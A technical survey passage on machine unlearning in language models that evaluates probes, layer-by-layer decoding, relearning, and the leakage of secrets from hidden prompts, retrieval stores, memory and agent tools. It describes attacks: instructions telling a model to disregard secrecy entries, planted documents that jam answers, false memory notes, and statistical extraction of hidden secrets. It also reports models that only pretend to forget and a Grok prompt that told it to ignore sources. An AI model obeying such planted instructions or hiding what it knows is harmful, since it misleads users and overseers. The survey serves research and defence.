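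A change of wording can alter a model's score even when it isn't meant as an attack. After RMU, the share of replies in the right format ranged from 23 per cent, when Jang and colleagues rewrote the questions as conversations, to 52 per cent in one of the translations. Accuracy ranged from 9 to 19 per cent when only correctly formatted replies counted, but from 27 to 33 per cent when it was measured from the probabilities of the four answer letters. Someone who saw the first score double might think an attack had recovered forgotten knowledge, when the model had mostly become better at replying with a letter.

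Other changes do bring knowledge back. *SepS* cites studies in which slight changes to a prompt's format were enough. Dang and colleagues found the opposite problem, in which a single harmless term from the forget set made unlearned models fail ordinary questions.

Cong and colleagues give an example that uses only ordinary questions. TOFU includes an author named Hsiao Yun-Hwa, who writes about leadership. The researchers asked for the full name of the leadership writer born in Taipei on a particular date. The models treated with gradient difference, NPO, RMU and SimNPO all gave the right name, while the retrained model made up the name Chien-Ming Li. The researchers then described the author only as a leadership writer whose father was a civil engineer and who had written books in English, and the same four models named Hsiao Yun-Hwa again.

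## Measurements inside the model and in its output statistics

An attack may fail because the fact is gone or because the attacker didn't find the right question. Researchers can also look for traces of a fact without getting the model to state it. Some examine the numbers a model computes before it answers, and others look for patterns across many harmless replies. Both approaches have found traces in models that revealed nothing when asked directly. But a trace doesn't always mean that the model still uses the fact or that an attacker could recover it.

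### Reading activations with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that a tester trains on a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes for every token. The model itself stays unchanged. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) used the simplest kind, a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here h₁, h₂, … are the activations, and training sets the weights w₁, w₂, … and the constant b. To look for Ragna Tveiten's birthplace, a tester could ask the model about several hundred other novelists, half of them born in Bergen, and record one layer's activations for each question. Training adjusts the probe until its score is positive for the Bergen novelists and negative for the rest. A positive score on a question about Tveiten then suggests that the activations link her to Bergen, even if the model answers "Lisbon".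 Her Norwegian name alone might produce that score, so the tester should repeat the procedure on a model that never trained on text about her.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but later layers may not use it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes this distinction and adds that a failed probe is poor evidence that the information is absent. The information may be in a form that a weighted sum can't pick out. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered grammatical structure more accurately than linear ones. However, more complex probes may infer something that the model never uses, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses.

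Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, tested the difference between presence and use in Pythia-70M, a small model that can recite several software licences and other stock texts. They paired each text with a paraphrase they wrote in the same style, which the model could not recite. They then trained a linear probe to tell the memorized texts from the paraphrases, leaving out one pair at a time and testing the probe on that pair. The probe therefore had to detect memorization in general, not the wording of one text.

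They then removed the pattern that the probe relied on from the activations of one layer:

h′ = h − (h · w) × w

Here w is the probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1, and h · w is the sum of the products of matching numbers in h and w. If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), then h · w is 3 and h′ is (0, 4). At that layer, the gap between the probe's accuracy and a control fell from 64 to 16 percentage points. The control was the probe's accuracy at telling apart two paraphrases, neither of them memorized. But the model still recited the texts, and the average probability of their tokens fell by only 5 to 11 per cent. Most of what the probe had detected was therefore not needed at that layer for recitation, although later layers partly rebuilt the pattern.

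A very low probe score can also mislead an auditor into thinking a pattern has been erased. Rupa and Andy trained the model to hide the pattern, then fitted a new probe, which labelled every left-out text wrongly at the last layer. Swapping the two labels would make every answer right, so the pattern was still detectable. Rupa and Andy therefore recommend reporting the accuracy or one minus the accuracy, whichever is larger.

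### Finding the layer where the answer disappears

A model normally converts activations into word probabilities only after its last layer. Layer-by-layer decoding, also called the logit lens, applies the same conversion after every layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at a middle layer, and that the model may use information that never appears as a top-ranked word.

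Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, used this technique on models trained to forget on request. They had in mind a company assistant that answers employees but withholds the same information from outsiders. The prompt contains a word between two special markers, followed by a question. If the marked word is "Paris" and the question is where to find the Eiffel Tower, the model should reply "forgot". If the marked word is "Japan", it should reply "Paris". Fine-tuning minimises:

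loss = −Σ ln P("forgot") − Σ ln P(true answer)

The first sum covers questions about the marked word, and the second covers all other questions.

After fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B replied "forgot" to 85 per cent of the questions it should have forgotten and answered 80 per cent of the others correctly. Both figures probably come from only 20 questions about real authors, because every score in that test is a multiple of 5. On general-knowledge questions, the model replied "forgot" to 92.3 per cent of those it should have forgotten and answered 42.7 per cent of the others correctly. The fine-tuning may have done little damage, because the same model with an ICUL prompt answered only 43.6 per cent correctly.

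In the Eiffel Tower example, layer-by-layer decoding gave "Paris" near the end of the prompt no matter which word had been marked. "Forgot" became the top word only in the last layer at the prompt's last token. Takashiro and colleagues conclude that the models "pretend to forget".

The design of the task makes this almost inevitable, because the model has to connect the Eiffel Tower with Paris to recognise that a question about the tower concerns the marked word. The result is therefore weak evidence about methods in which the model doesn't need the answer to hide it.

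The averages are also less clear than the example. Takashiro and colleagues scored how often the right answer was the top word across the layers. When more than the last layer was fine-tuned, the models scored 0.14 to 0.42 on unfamiliar kinds of question, but only 0.02 to 0.06 on the questions about real authors. They give no score for an untreated model, so readers can't tell how much of this is due to forgetting.

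When they fine-tuned only the last layer, the score was zero in seven of eight tests, which they interpret as more aggressive forgetting. But that training doesn't change the earlier layers, which keep whatever knowledge they had, so the zeros more likely reflect how much layer-by-layer decoding can miss.

### Asking a model to repeat a corrupted question

ECO's noise seems to work at an earlier stage. Liu and colleagues examined how models process a corrupted prompt by asking them to repeat one. They added noise only to the text to be repeated, not to the instruction. Without noise, every model repeated the text exactly. The table summarises Llama-3-70B-Instruct's attempts to repeat a question about how Harry Potter proves he is the master of the Elder Wand.

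| Noise strength | When told to repeat the question | When asked to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeated it exactly | Disputed that Harry proves this |
| 5 | Gave a simpler question about defeating Voldemort | Offered a brief introduction |
| 10 | Produced nonsense that included "Wand" | Mentioned the series and J.K. Rowling |
| 15 | Asked for the text to repeat | Discussed the television series *Stranger Things* |

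Liu and colleagues call the corrupted tokens "ghost tokens", which a model can answer but not repeat. They report the same pattern in 15 models. However, "answer" overstates what happened at the highest strength, where the reply was about a different subject. A reply can still reflect some of the original topic. At strength 15, the model could repeat none of a computer-security question about a stack, a way of organising memory, but still explained what a stack is. These are single replies, and another run might differ.

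The test suggests that the noise destroys the question before the model can look up the answer, whereas Takashiro and colleagues' models appear to find the answer and then suppress it. Losing the question would explain why Liu and colleagues found no trace of the right answers in the output scores for corrupted questions, though they did not examine the model's layers and suggest that others do so.

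### Giving a number away by avoiding it

A model that withholds a fact too carefully can reveal it through replies about something else. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, put a secret number in the hidden prompts of eight commercial models, with an instruction never to reveal it. All the models refused when asked for it directly. The researchers then made harmless requests, such as "Generate 20 random 2-digit numbers", and measured how strongly each model avoided the secret:

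suppression = 1 − P(secret) ÷ 10^(−N)

N is the number of digits, and P(secret) is the secret's share of the N-digit numbers in the model's replies. For a two-digit secret, the chance rate is 10^(−2), or 0.01. Suppose the secret is 42 and the model produces 10,000 two-digit numbers. A model choosing uniformly at random would produce 42 about 100 times. If this model produces it only 37 times, P(secret) is 0.0037 and suppression is 1 − 0.0037/0.01 = 0.63, the value measured for Claude Opus 4.6. Suppression is 1 if the model never produces the secret and 0 if it produces it at the chance rate.

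An attacker with only a few replies can't identify the secret just by looking for the missing number, because other numbers will be missing too. Among 200 two-digit numbers drawn evenly at random, about 13 of the 100 possibilities would be missing by chance, and models don't choose evenly. Fairoze and colleagues therefore gave each model up to 1,000 secrets of their own choosing, collected its replies, and trained a small language model to predict the secret from them. With the best request and prediction method, they recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With more training data and follow-up questions based on the digits already guessed, they also recovered 82 per cent of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6, where a blind guess would succeed once in 10,000 attempts.

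Stronger wording often made the leak worse. The table shows the percentage of digits recovered from two-digit secrets under three of the five instructions tested. Random guessing would recover 10 per cent.

| Model | Long formal policy | Standard instruction | One short line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 43 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62 | 42 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68 | 70 | 69 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception and avoided the secret almost completely under every wording of the instruction. Each cell covers only ten secrets, and the researchers trained the predictor on replies given under the standard instruction. That training could have lowered the scores in the other columns, but it can't explain why two models leaked more under the long policy.

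Across the eight models, those with more suppression generally leaked more, but this pattern comes mainly from the difference between models that leaked a lot and those that hardly leaked. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked more than GPT-5.4 despite less suppression (0.63 versus 0.69). A separate test gives better evidence that the secrecy instruction is responsible: when the prompt also contained other numbers of the same length, the researchers could not recover those numbers better than chance.

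A model can leak a number through the rest of its text, as well as by avoiding the number. In another test, Fairoze and colleagues used 178 real users' prompts and deleted every digit from the replies. They still recovered a one-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 in 61 per cent of cases, using the content and style of the remaining text.

These secrets were in the prompt rather than the weights, so the finding applies most directly to operators who hide a fact by naming it in a secret instruction. If the instruction said never to reveal that Tveiten was born in Bergen, a user might ask for many lists of random Norwegian cities and notice that Bergen was unusually rare. The researchers did not test secrets written in words, but they could often infer from ordinary emails and other texts that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote whether its prompt contained a given personal memory.

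For short numbers, they suggest training the model to produce the secret at the chance rate. With secrets in ordinary language, nobody can list all the alternatives the model should treat equally.

### Bringing the secret back with training

Rupa and Andy also studied relearning, in a small model with about 810,000 parameters they had trained to complete a sentence with a secret number. They cut the number's probability from 1 to about 0.0001 by editing one of the model's 32 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They then retrained the edited model on the secret. In the fastest case, the probability rose back above 0.9 after one step. A probe had classified the edited model's activations perfectly throughout.

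Training on background text that didn't contain the secret had no such effect. The edited model's probability for the secret stayed below 0.0026 for all 50 steps, while the unedited model's was 0.99998 after the first step. In a model with random starting weights, the probability stayed below 0.016.

The secret's return after one step is weaker evidence than it seems, because Rupa and Andy don't report how quickly a model that had never seen the secret would learn it. In such a small network, that might also take very few steps. The unedited model needed two steps by the same measure, although it had never lost the secret. They also acknowledge that a probe is bound to score perfectly when a model holds only one secret, because the probe only has to recognise that text.

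The background-text result may not hold for larger models, since ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments.

Another of Rupa and Andy's experiments includes the missing comparison. They trained a model that had memorized nine strings to imitate one that had memorized none, until the first model's probability of completing the strings fell to about 0.00003. A probe tested on strings left out of its training was still 92 per cent accurate on the imitator, but no more than 66 per cent accurate on the model it imitated. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' relearning results, although the probe detects only that a string was memorized, not how it continues.

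Secrets that researchers plant in a model may also leave different traces from knowledge it acquired in its original training. When Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M to memorize a new string, a probe trained on texts the model had memorized naturally did no better than chance on that string at nearly every layer. Results from planted facts, such as those about TOFU's fictitious authors, may therefore not apply to the books and web pages in a model's original training data.

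### Do traces matter if users can't reach them?

If users never see a model's weights, as Liu and colleagues assume, someone could argue that traces in its middle layers are harmless.

Users who see only text can't use probes, layer-by-layer decoding or relearning, which all require access to the model's activations or training. They can still exploit statistical leakage, because the attack by Fairoze and colleagues used only ordinary replies. That attack requires the attacker to know which model holds the secret and how long the secret is, and the hidden prompt has to single out the value to protect. Collecting the replies from Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $134 for two-digit secrets and $5,000 for the four-digit attack, and the resulting predictor works against every user of that model.

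The argument is weaker when a service also returns token probabilities, because an answer that a model drops only in its last layer might still rank a close second.

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights, which makes relearning possible. Training on related text, such as Tveiten's interviews and reviews of her novels, might bring back a birthplace that the text doesn't mention. An attacker would have no reason to train on the birthplace itself, because they would have to know it already. Rupa and Andy's background text was a mild version of this test, and the edited model passed.

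Anyone who holds the weights can use all of these techniques, so for them the argument fails completely.

Whether users can reach a trace also doesn't matter to a person who asked a company to delete their data and wants to know what it still holds. Under the weight standard, a trace counts against the company even if no user sees it. Rupa and Andy intend their probe for an outside auditor with access to the weights and activations. The auditor would also need a comparison model that never saw the data, because a probe can succeed for reasons other than a trace of the data. On an untrained copy of Pythia-70M with random weights, the probe's average lead was more than half of what it was on the trained model.

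## Planted text in search-connected and deployed systems

A chatbot that searches the web or a company's files answers partly from text that other people wrote. An operator or an attacker can therefore suppress a fact by adding a document, without changing the user's question or the model's weights. But search can also return a fact that the model no longer gives from memory. In one set of experiments, search undid more than half of the effect of unlearning.

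### How a document reaches the prompt

Systems that fetch documents and put them in the prompt use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Before anyone asks a question, an embedding model turns each document in the store into a list of numbers, d. It turns the user's question into another list, q, and a program compares the two:

similarity = (q · d) ÷ (length of q × length of d)

If q is (3, 4), a document at (4, 3) has a similarity of 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, while one at (5, 0) has a similarity of 0.6. Real lists have hundreds of numbers or more. The program picks the most similar documents, perhaps five, and pastes them into the model's prompt.

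This ranking measures whether a document is about the same subject as the question, not whether the document is true or who wrote it. If four pages in the store say that Ragna Tveiten was born in Bergen, anyone who can add a fifth page about her birthplace can probably get their text into the prompt beside them. Many systems search material that strangers can write, such as reviews, forum posts and web pages.

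### Entries that tell the model to keep a secret

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *When Machine Unlearning Meets Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, made this into a tool for operators. For each topic to suppress, the operator adds entries to the document store. Each entry contains a description of the topic, so that the search finds it, and a constraint telling the model to keep the topic secret. For Harry Potter, the description summarises the series and lists its books. The constraint forbids any content about its characters, plots or places, and states that this instruction has the highest priority.

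The model that is supposed to forget writes the descriptions, normally five per topic, each covering a different aspect. GPT-4o writes the constraint. If the model still answers a question about the topic when the constraint is in its prompt, GPT-4o writes another constraint.

The main test used 100 topics from Wikipedia with five questions each, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply showed forgetting. With the entries, replies showed forgetting on 99.2 per cent of questions for GPT-4o, 99.5 per cent for Gemini and 99.8 per cent for Llama-2-7B, compared with 5.8, 4.6 and 13.8 per cent with in-context unlearning. On five other models, the entries worked at least 97.6 per cent of the time.

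These figures measure whether the system declines to answer. The judge's instructions give "Sorry, I do not know" as an example reply, and the constraints are designed to produce refusals. Such refusals reveal that the operator is hiding something.

The entry needs both its description and its constraints. With descriptions alone, the search found the right entry 98.6 per cent of the time, but the model withheld the topic on only 5.2 per cent of questions. With constraints alone, the search found the right entry 19.4 per cent of the time, and the model withheld the topic on 22.5 per cent of questions.

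In most of these experiments GPT-4o also did the searching, and in the main test it never missed an entry. Two ordinary search methods found the right entry for 98.2 and 97.6 per cent of questions, but failed on questions that didn't name the topic. So someone who asked where the author of a particular novel was born, without naming Tveiten, might get an answer. Suppressing five topics took 63 seconds, compared with 4,752 for gradient ascent, but this doesn't include the time GPT-4o takes to search the store for every later question.

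The method is a poor fit for deletion requests because, to suppress a single training record, the operator uses the record itself as the description. In Wang and colleagues' example, the entry contains a woman's name, home address and email address, followed by an instruction to keep them secret. The system adds these details to the prompt whenever someone asks about her. Wang and colleagues criticise in-context unlearning for storing sensitive examples, but their own entries also store them.

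Rewording the questions hardly changed the success rate, which stayed at 97.1 per cent or higher. Wang and colleagues present this as protection against ununlearning, but rewording doesn't test the case that concerned Shumailov and colleagues, in which users supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. Under common jailbreaks, the success rate on GPT-4o stayed above 87 per cent.

An attacker who knew how the method worked did much better. In the test, this attacker told Llama-2-7B to disregard the secrecy entry and quoted as much of the entry as the attacker had learned. The table shows how often the model still kept the secret, in per cent.

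| Share of the entry known to the attacker | Single records | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 83.5 |
| 40 per cent | 67.2 | 65.9 |
| 80 per cent | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| All | 21.5 | 20.2 |

Wang and colleagues consider the cases in the lower rows unlikely in practice because operators would protect the entries. That may be optimistic, since the model receives the full text of an entry each time someone asks about the topic, and users have often extracted hidden prompts. Even an attacker who had seen none of the text succeeded about one time in six.

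### One document that makes a system decline

Attackers can exploit retrieval in a similar way. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) showed that one planted document can stop a system from answering a chosen question, an attack they call jamming. A business owner might use it to keep bad reviews out of an automatic summary, or a person with a criminal record to hide news reports.

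After the attack, the system responds that it lacks the information or that answering would be unsafe or misleading. When asked how many seasons of the series *Goliath* were on Amazon, one system replied that its documents didn't mention the number. It had answered the question before the attack, and the attacker had removed nothing from its document store.

The researchers used two stores, one with 2.6 million Wikipedia documents and one with 8.8 million web documents, and 100 questions from each. They counted an attack as successful if the system answered the question before they added the document but not afterwards. Across six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, success rates ranged from 28 to 73 per cent. Llama-2-7B was among the most vulnerable, at 58 to 72 per cent, and Mistral-7B was the least vulnerable, at 28 to 45 per cent.

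The search retrieved the planted document for its target question more than 97 per cent of the time and never for any other question. An operator who checked a sample of other questions would therefore find nothing wrong. Users may not notice either, because models often decline to answer. Unlike a false birthplace, "I don't know" gives them nothing to check against another source. Shafran and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on a standard safety benchmark tended to be easier to jam, possibly because they were already more inclined to refuse.

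The attack assumes that the attacker knows the exact wording of the question and can keep editing the document while watching how the system responds. Documents made for one of the six models rarely worked on another, with success rates of 0 to 19 per cent. In a small trial against commercial models, documents made for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash each jammed three questions out of ten, and those made for GPT-4o jammed one. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

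Shafran and colleagues evaluated several defences:

- **Filtering by perplexity:** Perplexity is high when a language model finds a text improbable. The documents from their main method have unusually high perplexity, so a filter can look for it.
- **Paraphrasing:** The system rewords the question or the documents, which targets an attack built around one exact wording.
- **Retrieving more documents:** The planted text makes up a smaller share of the prompt.
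- **Training against prompt injection:** The model learns to ignore instructions that appear in retrieved documents.

The last defence is suited to planted commands, which jammed up to 90 per cent of questions in the most vulnerable setting. The researchers' main method uses no commands, so they expect this defence to affect it less. The same training could disable the secrecy entries that Wang and colleagues propose, which rely on instructions in retrieved documents. To use both, an operator would have to give the model a way to tell trusted entries from the rest.

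### False entries in an assistant's memory

Some assistants save notes from past conversations and later retrieve them by similarity, as other systems retrieve documents. In *ER-MIA*, Piehl, Xi and colleagues (2026) planted false notes in two such memory systems, Mem0 and A-mem. The attacker has no access to the model or the memory and can only chat with the assistant, which may save what the attacker types.

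The tests of the attack used questions about long conversations spread over many sessions. In one version, the attacker knows what the earlier conversations contained but not what anyone will ask later. In the other, the attacker targets particular questions. The false notes made assistants fail on questions they had previously answered correctly, even though the correct notes were still in memory. In the targeted version, one false note per question was enough to cause lasting errors.

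A false note in an assistant's memory can affect every later conversation that retrieves it, while an instruction planted in an ordinary conversation may disappear when that conversation ends. To harm someone else this way, an attacker must get messages into a memory that the other person's assistant uses. This could happen when colleagues share an assistant or when an assistant saves notes on incoming email, but it is less likely with a private account.

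### How tools bring a forgotten fact back

An agent is a model that can take several steps and use tools such as web search before it answers. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when an unlearned model becomes an agent. They used NPO, among other methods, to make small Qwen models forget either 100 famous people from the RWKU benchmark or the Harry Potter books. They then asked the models about the forgotten material, with and without access to tools. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how much of the correct answers the replies contained.

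| Material and model | Untreated, no tools | NPO, no tools | Untreated, tools | NPO, tools | NPO and extra training, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, Qwen3-4B | 57.7 | 44.6 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 47.5 |
| People, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 | 35.1 | 67.6 | 61.7 | 41.5 |
| People, Qwen3-8B | 58.2 | 28.3 | 86.7 | 86.0 | 33.8 |
| Books, Qwen3-4B | 37.9 | 9.7 | 43.3 | 29.8 | 15.8 |
| Books, Qwen2.5-7B | 17.7 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 32.9 | 22.4 |

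Tools raise the untreated models' scores too, so the fairest measure is the gap between treated and untreated models. For Qwen3-8B treated with NPO, the gap was 29.9 points without tools and 0.7 with them. In the other rows, tools closed between 52 and 74 per cent of the gap. The tools included a local database of Harry Potter passages and another about famous people, so the answers were easy to find. An agent would probably recover less about an obscure person.

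Whether this counts as a failure of unlearning depends on the standard. A retrained reference model with the same tools could look up the same answers, so an agent could give them and still match that model. The experiments didn't include a retrained model. Chen and colleagues accept that looking up a fact and citing its source is not always a failure. They are concerned with cases where the answer must not appear at all, such as when a developer's writing assistant finds and reproduces a copyrighted passage.

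The last column shows the effect of a second round of training, in which the model practises with tools and receives a reward for each attempt. When the question is about forgotten material, another language model assigns one of five rewards:

- **+1.0** for a refusal or an uninformative reply
- **+0.3** for an ambiguous reply that doesn't clearly reveal the answer
- **−0.5** for a risky search that exposes nothing
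- **−1.0** if related information appears along the way
- **−2.0** if the final reply reveals the answer

For each question, the model makes four attempts. Training makes an attempt more or less likely according to how it compares with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose four attempts receive rewards of 1, −0.5, −1 and −2. The average is −0.625 and the standard deviation is 1.08, so the advantages are about 1.5, 0.1, −0.3 and −1.3. Training strongly reinforces the refusal, which received 1, and slightly reinforces the risky search, which received −0.5, because the other two attempts were worse. Chen and colleagues therefore steer some attempts towards safe answers so that the model has better examples to learn from. Separate rewards for questions about other material discourage the model from refusing everything or abandoning its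 tools.

The training lowered the score in every row of the table, and it still helped when the researchers replaced several search tools with similar ones. But Qwen3-4B used a tool on 63.6 per cent of the questions about forgotten people, down from 76.6 per cent. The scores with tools also stayed above those of the NPO models without tools.

This protection is aimed at developers who build agents from a released model, but those developers have the weights. A determined one could train the reluctance away or have a different model read the search results.

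### When memory and search give contradictory results

In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) seem to have found that search has the opposite effect. They used each of three methods to make two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3, forget ten of TOFU's invented authors. They then connected the six models to Mem0, to a search tool for local author profiles, or to both. The table shows the average percentage overlap between the models' answers and the right answers.

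| Connection | Forgotten authors | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7 | 34.9 |
| Memory | 33.7 | 56.8 |
| Search | 12.9 | 17.3 |

Search lowered the scores for both groups of authors by a similar amount, so it mostly made the models worse at answering. Qwen3 left between 24 and 58 per cent of the questions about forgotten authors blank. These agents couldn't use search well enough for the experiment to test whether search recovers forgotten facts.

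Lin and colleagues conclude that memory restored some of the forgotten knowledge, since it raised the scores for the forgotten authors in five of the six models. But the paper is inconsistent about what the agents could look up. It describes a search collection covering all 200 authors, while according to a caption, neither the memory nor the profile store contains any record of the forgotten ones. The scores fit the caption better, because memory added 22 points for the other authors but only 4 for the forgotten ones. The smaller gain could come from notes that helped the models match the wording of the reference answers, rather than from retrieved facts.

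### Leaks outside the final answer

An agent's text may contain a secret somewhere other than the final answer. *K-Bench*, by Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), checks an agent's reasoning, tool calls, tool results, retrieved passages, final answer and a summary requested afterwards. The secrets are the birth dates, addresses, occupations and employers of 5,000 invented people. In each experiment, the researchers put them in just one place: the weights, the prompt, a collection of text passages or a database.

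When the secrets were in Llama-3.1-8B's weights, the final answer revealed them for 15.2 per cent of questions, and the final answer and summary together revealed them for 68.2 per cent. TOFU and similar benchmarks also detect secrets in the weights, because they question the model directly. But they test only the weights, so they miss secrets in the prompt, the text passages or the database. Agents built on Llama-3.1-8B leaked those secrets for 22 to 86 per cent of questions, depending on where the secrets were.

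When the secrets were in a database, filtering the agent's reasoning reduced leaks in the final answer from 83.2 to 46.3 per cent. But the secrets still appeared in the tool results for 85.7 per cent of questions, about the same as before. This matters if users can open the tool results or the operator logs them. The obvious remedy is to delete the record from the database, which none of these methods do, but Wang and colleagues point out that finding every relevant entry in a large and changing store can be difficult.

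An agent that stops working will also stop leaking, so Yu and colleagues combine three measures into one score:

K-Score = (1 − leakage) × (1 − change in answers about other people) × (1 − added failures)

The last term is the increase in the share of runs that break down before the agent gives a proper answer. ECO, which adds noise to the embeddings of flagged questions, shows why this term is needed. With the secrets in the database, ECO cut leakage to zero for Llama-3.1-8B and left answers about other people unchanged. But failed runs on the forbidden questions rose from 9 to 73 per cent, so the score is about 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.36. The published figure, which uses a finer measure of leakage, is 0.345. With Mistral-7B, failures rose only from 4 to 5 per cent, and the score was 0.91.

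ECO came closest to selective forgetting of all the methods tested. It probably works even for a database because the noise hides the person's name, so the agent doesn't know whom to look up. But *K-Bench* uses a fixed set of questions, and disguised questions are the main threat to ECO's classifier. An agent that repeatedly breaks down when someone asks about Tveiten also gives the questioner a strong hint that Tveiten's name is on a list.

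Yu and colleagues also tested 20 published methods, most of which change the weights, on secrets stored in the weights of three models. None was shown to remove them. The rankings depended heavily on the model. FLAT had the best score on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.763, but made the agents built on Mistral-7B and Qwen3.5-9B unusable. The methods had roughly equal training budgets and some were modified, so a poor result here doesn't refute what a method's developers reported.

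### Cases in public systems

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. The instruction appeared in the reasoning Grok displayed. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed it and said that an employee had added it without approval and that the company had since removed it.

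Grok had access to the sources, but the operator suppressed them with a prompt instruction to disregard them. This came to light because Grok repeated the instruction in its visible reasoning. If that reasoning had been hidden, users might have seen only answers that left out some sources. Known cases are only those that somebody detected, so we can't infer from them how common the practice is.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released with public weights in January 2025, often declined to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square or repeated the Chinese government's position. The next month the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version it had trained further to answer such questions. Anyone with the weights could undo the refusals in this way. But the extra training may have taught the model some of the answers, so this doesn't show that they were already stored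 in R1's weights. Testing that would require comparing R1 with a similar model that had never been trained on text about the events, to see whether R1 learned the answers faster.
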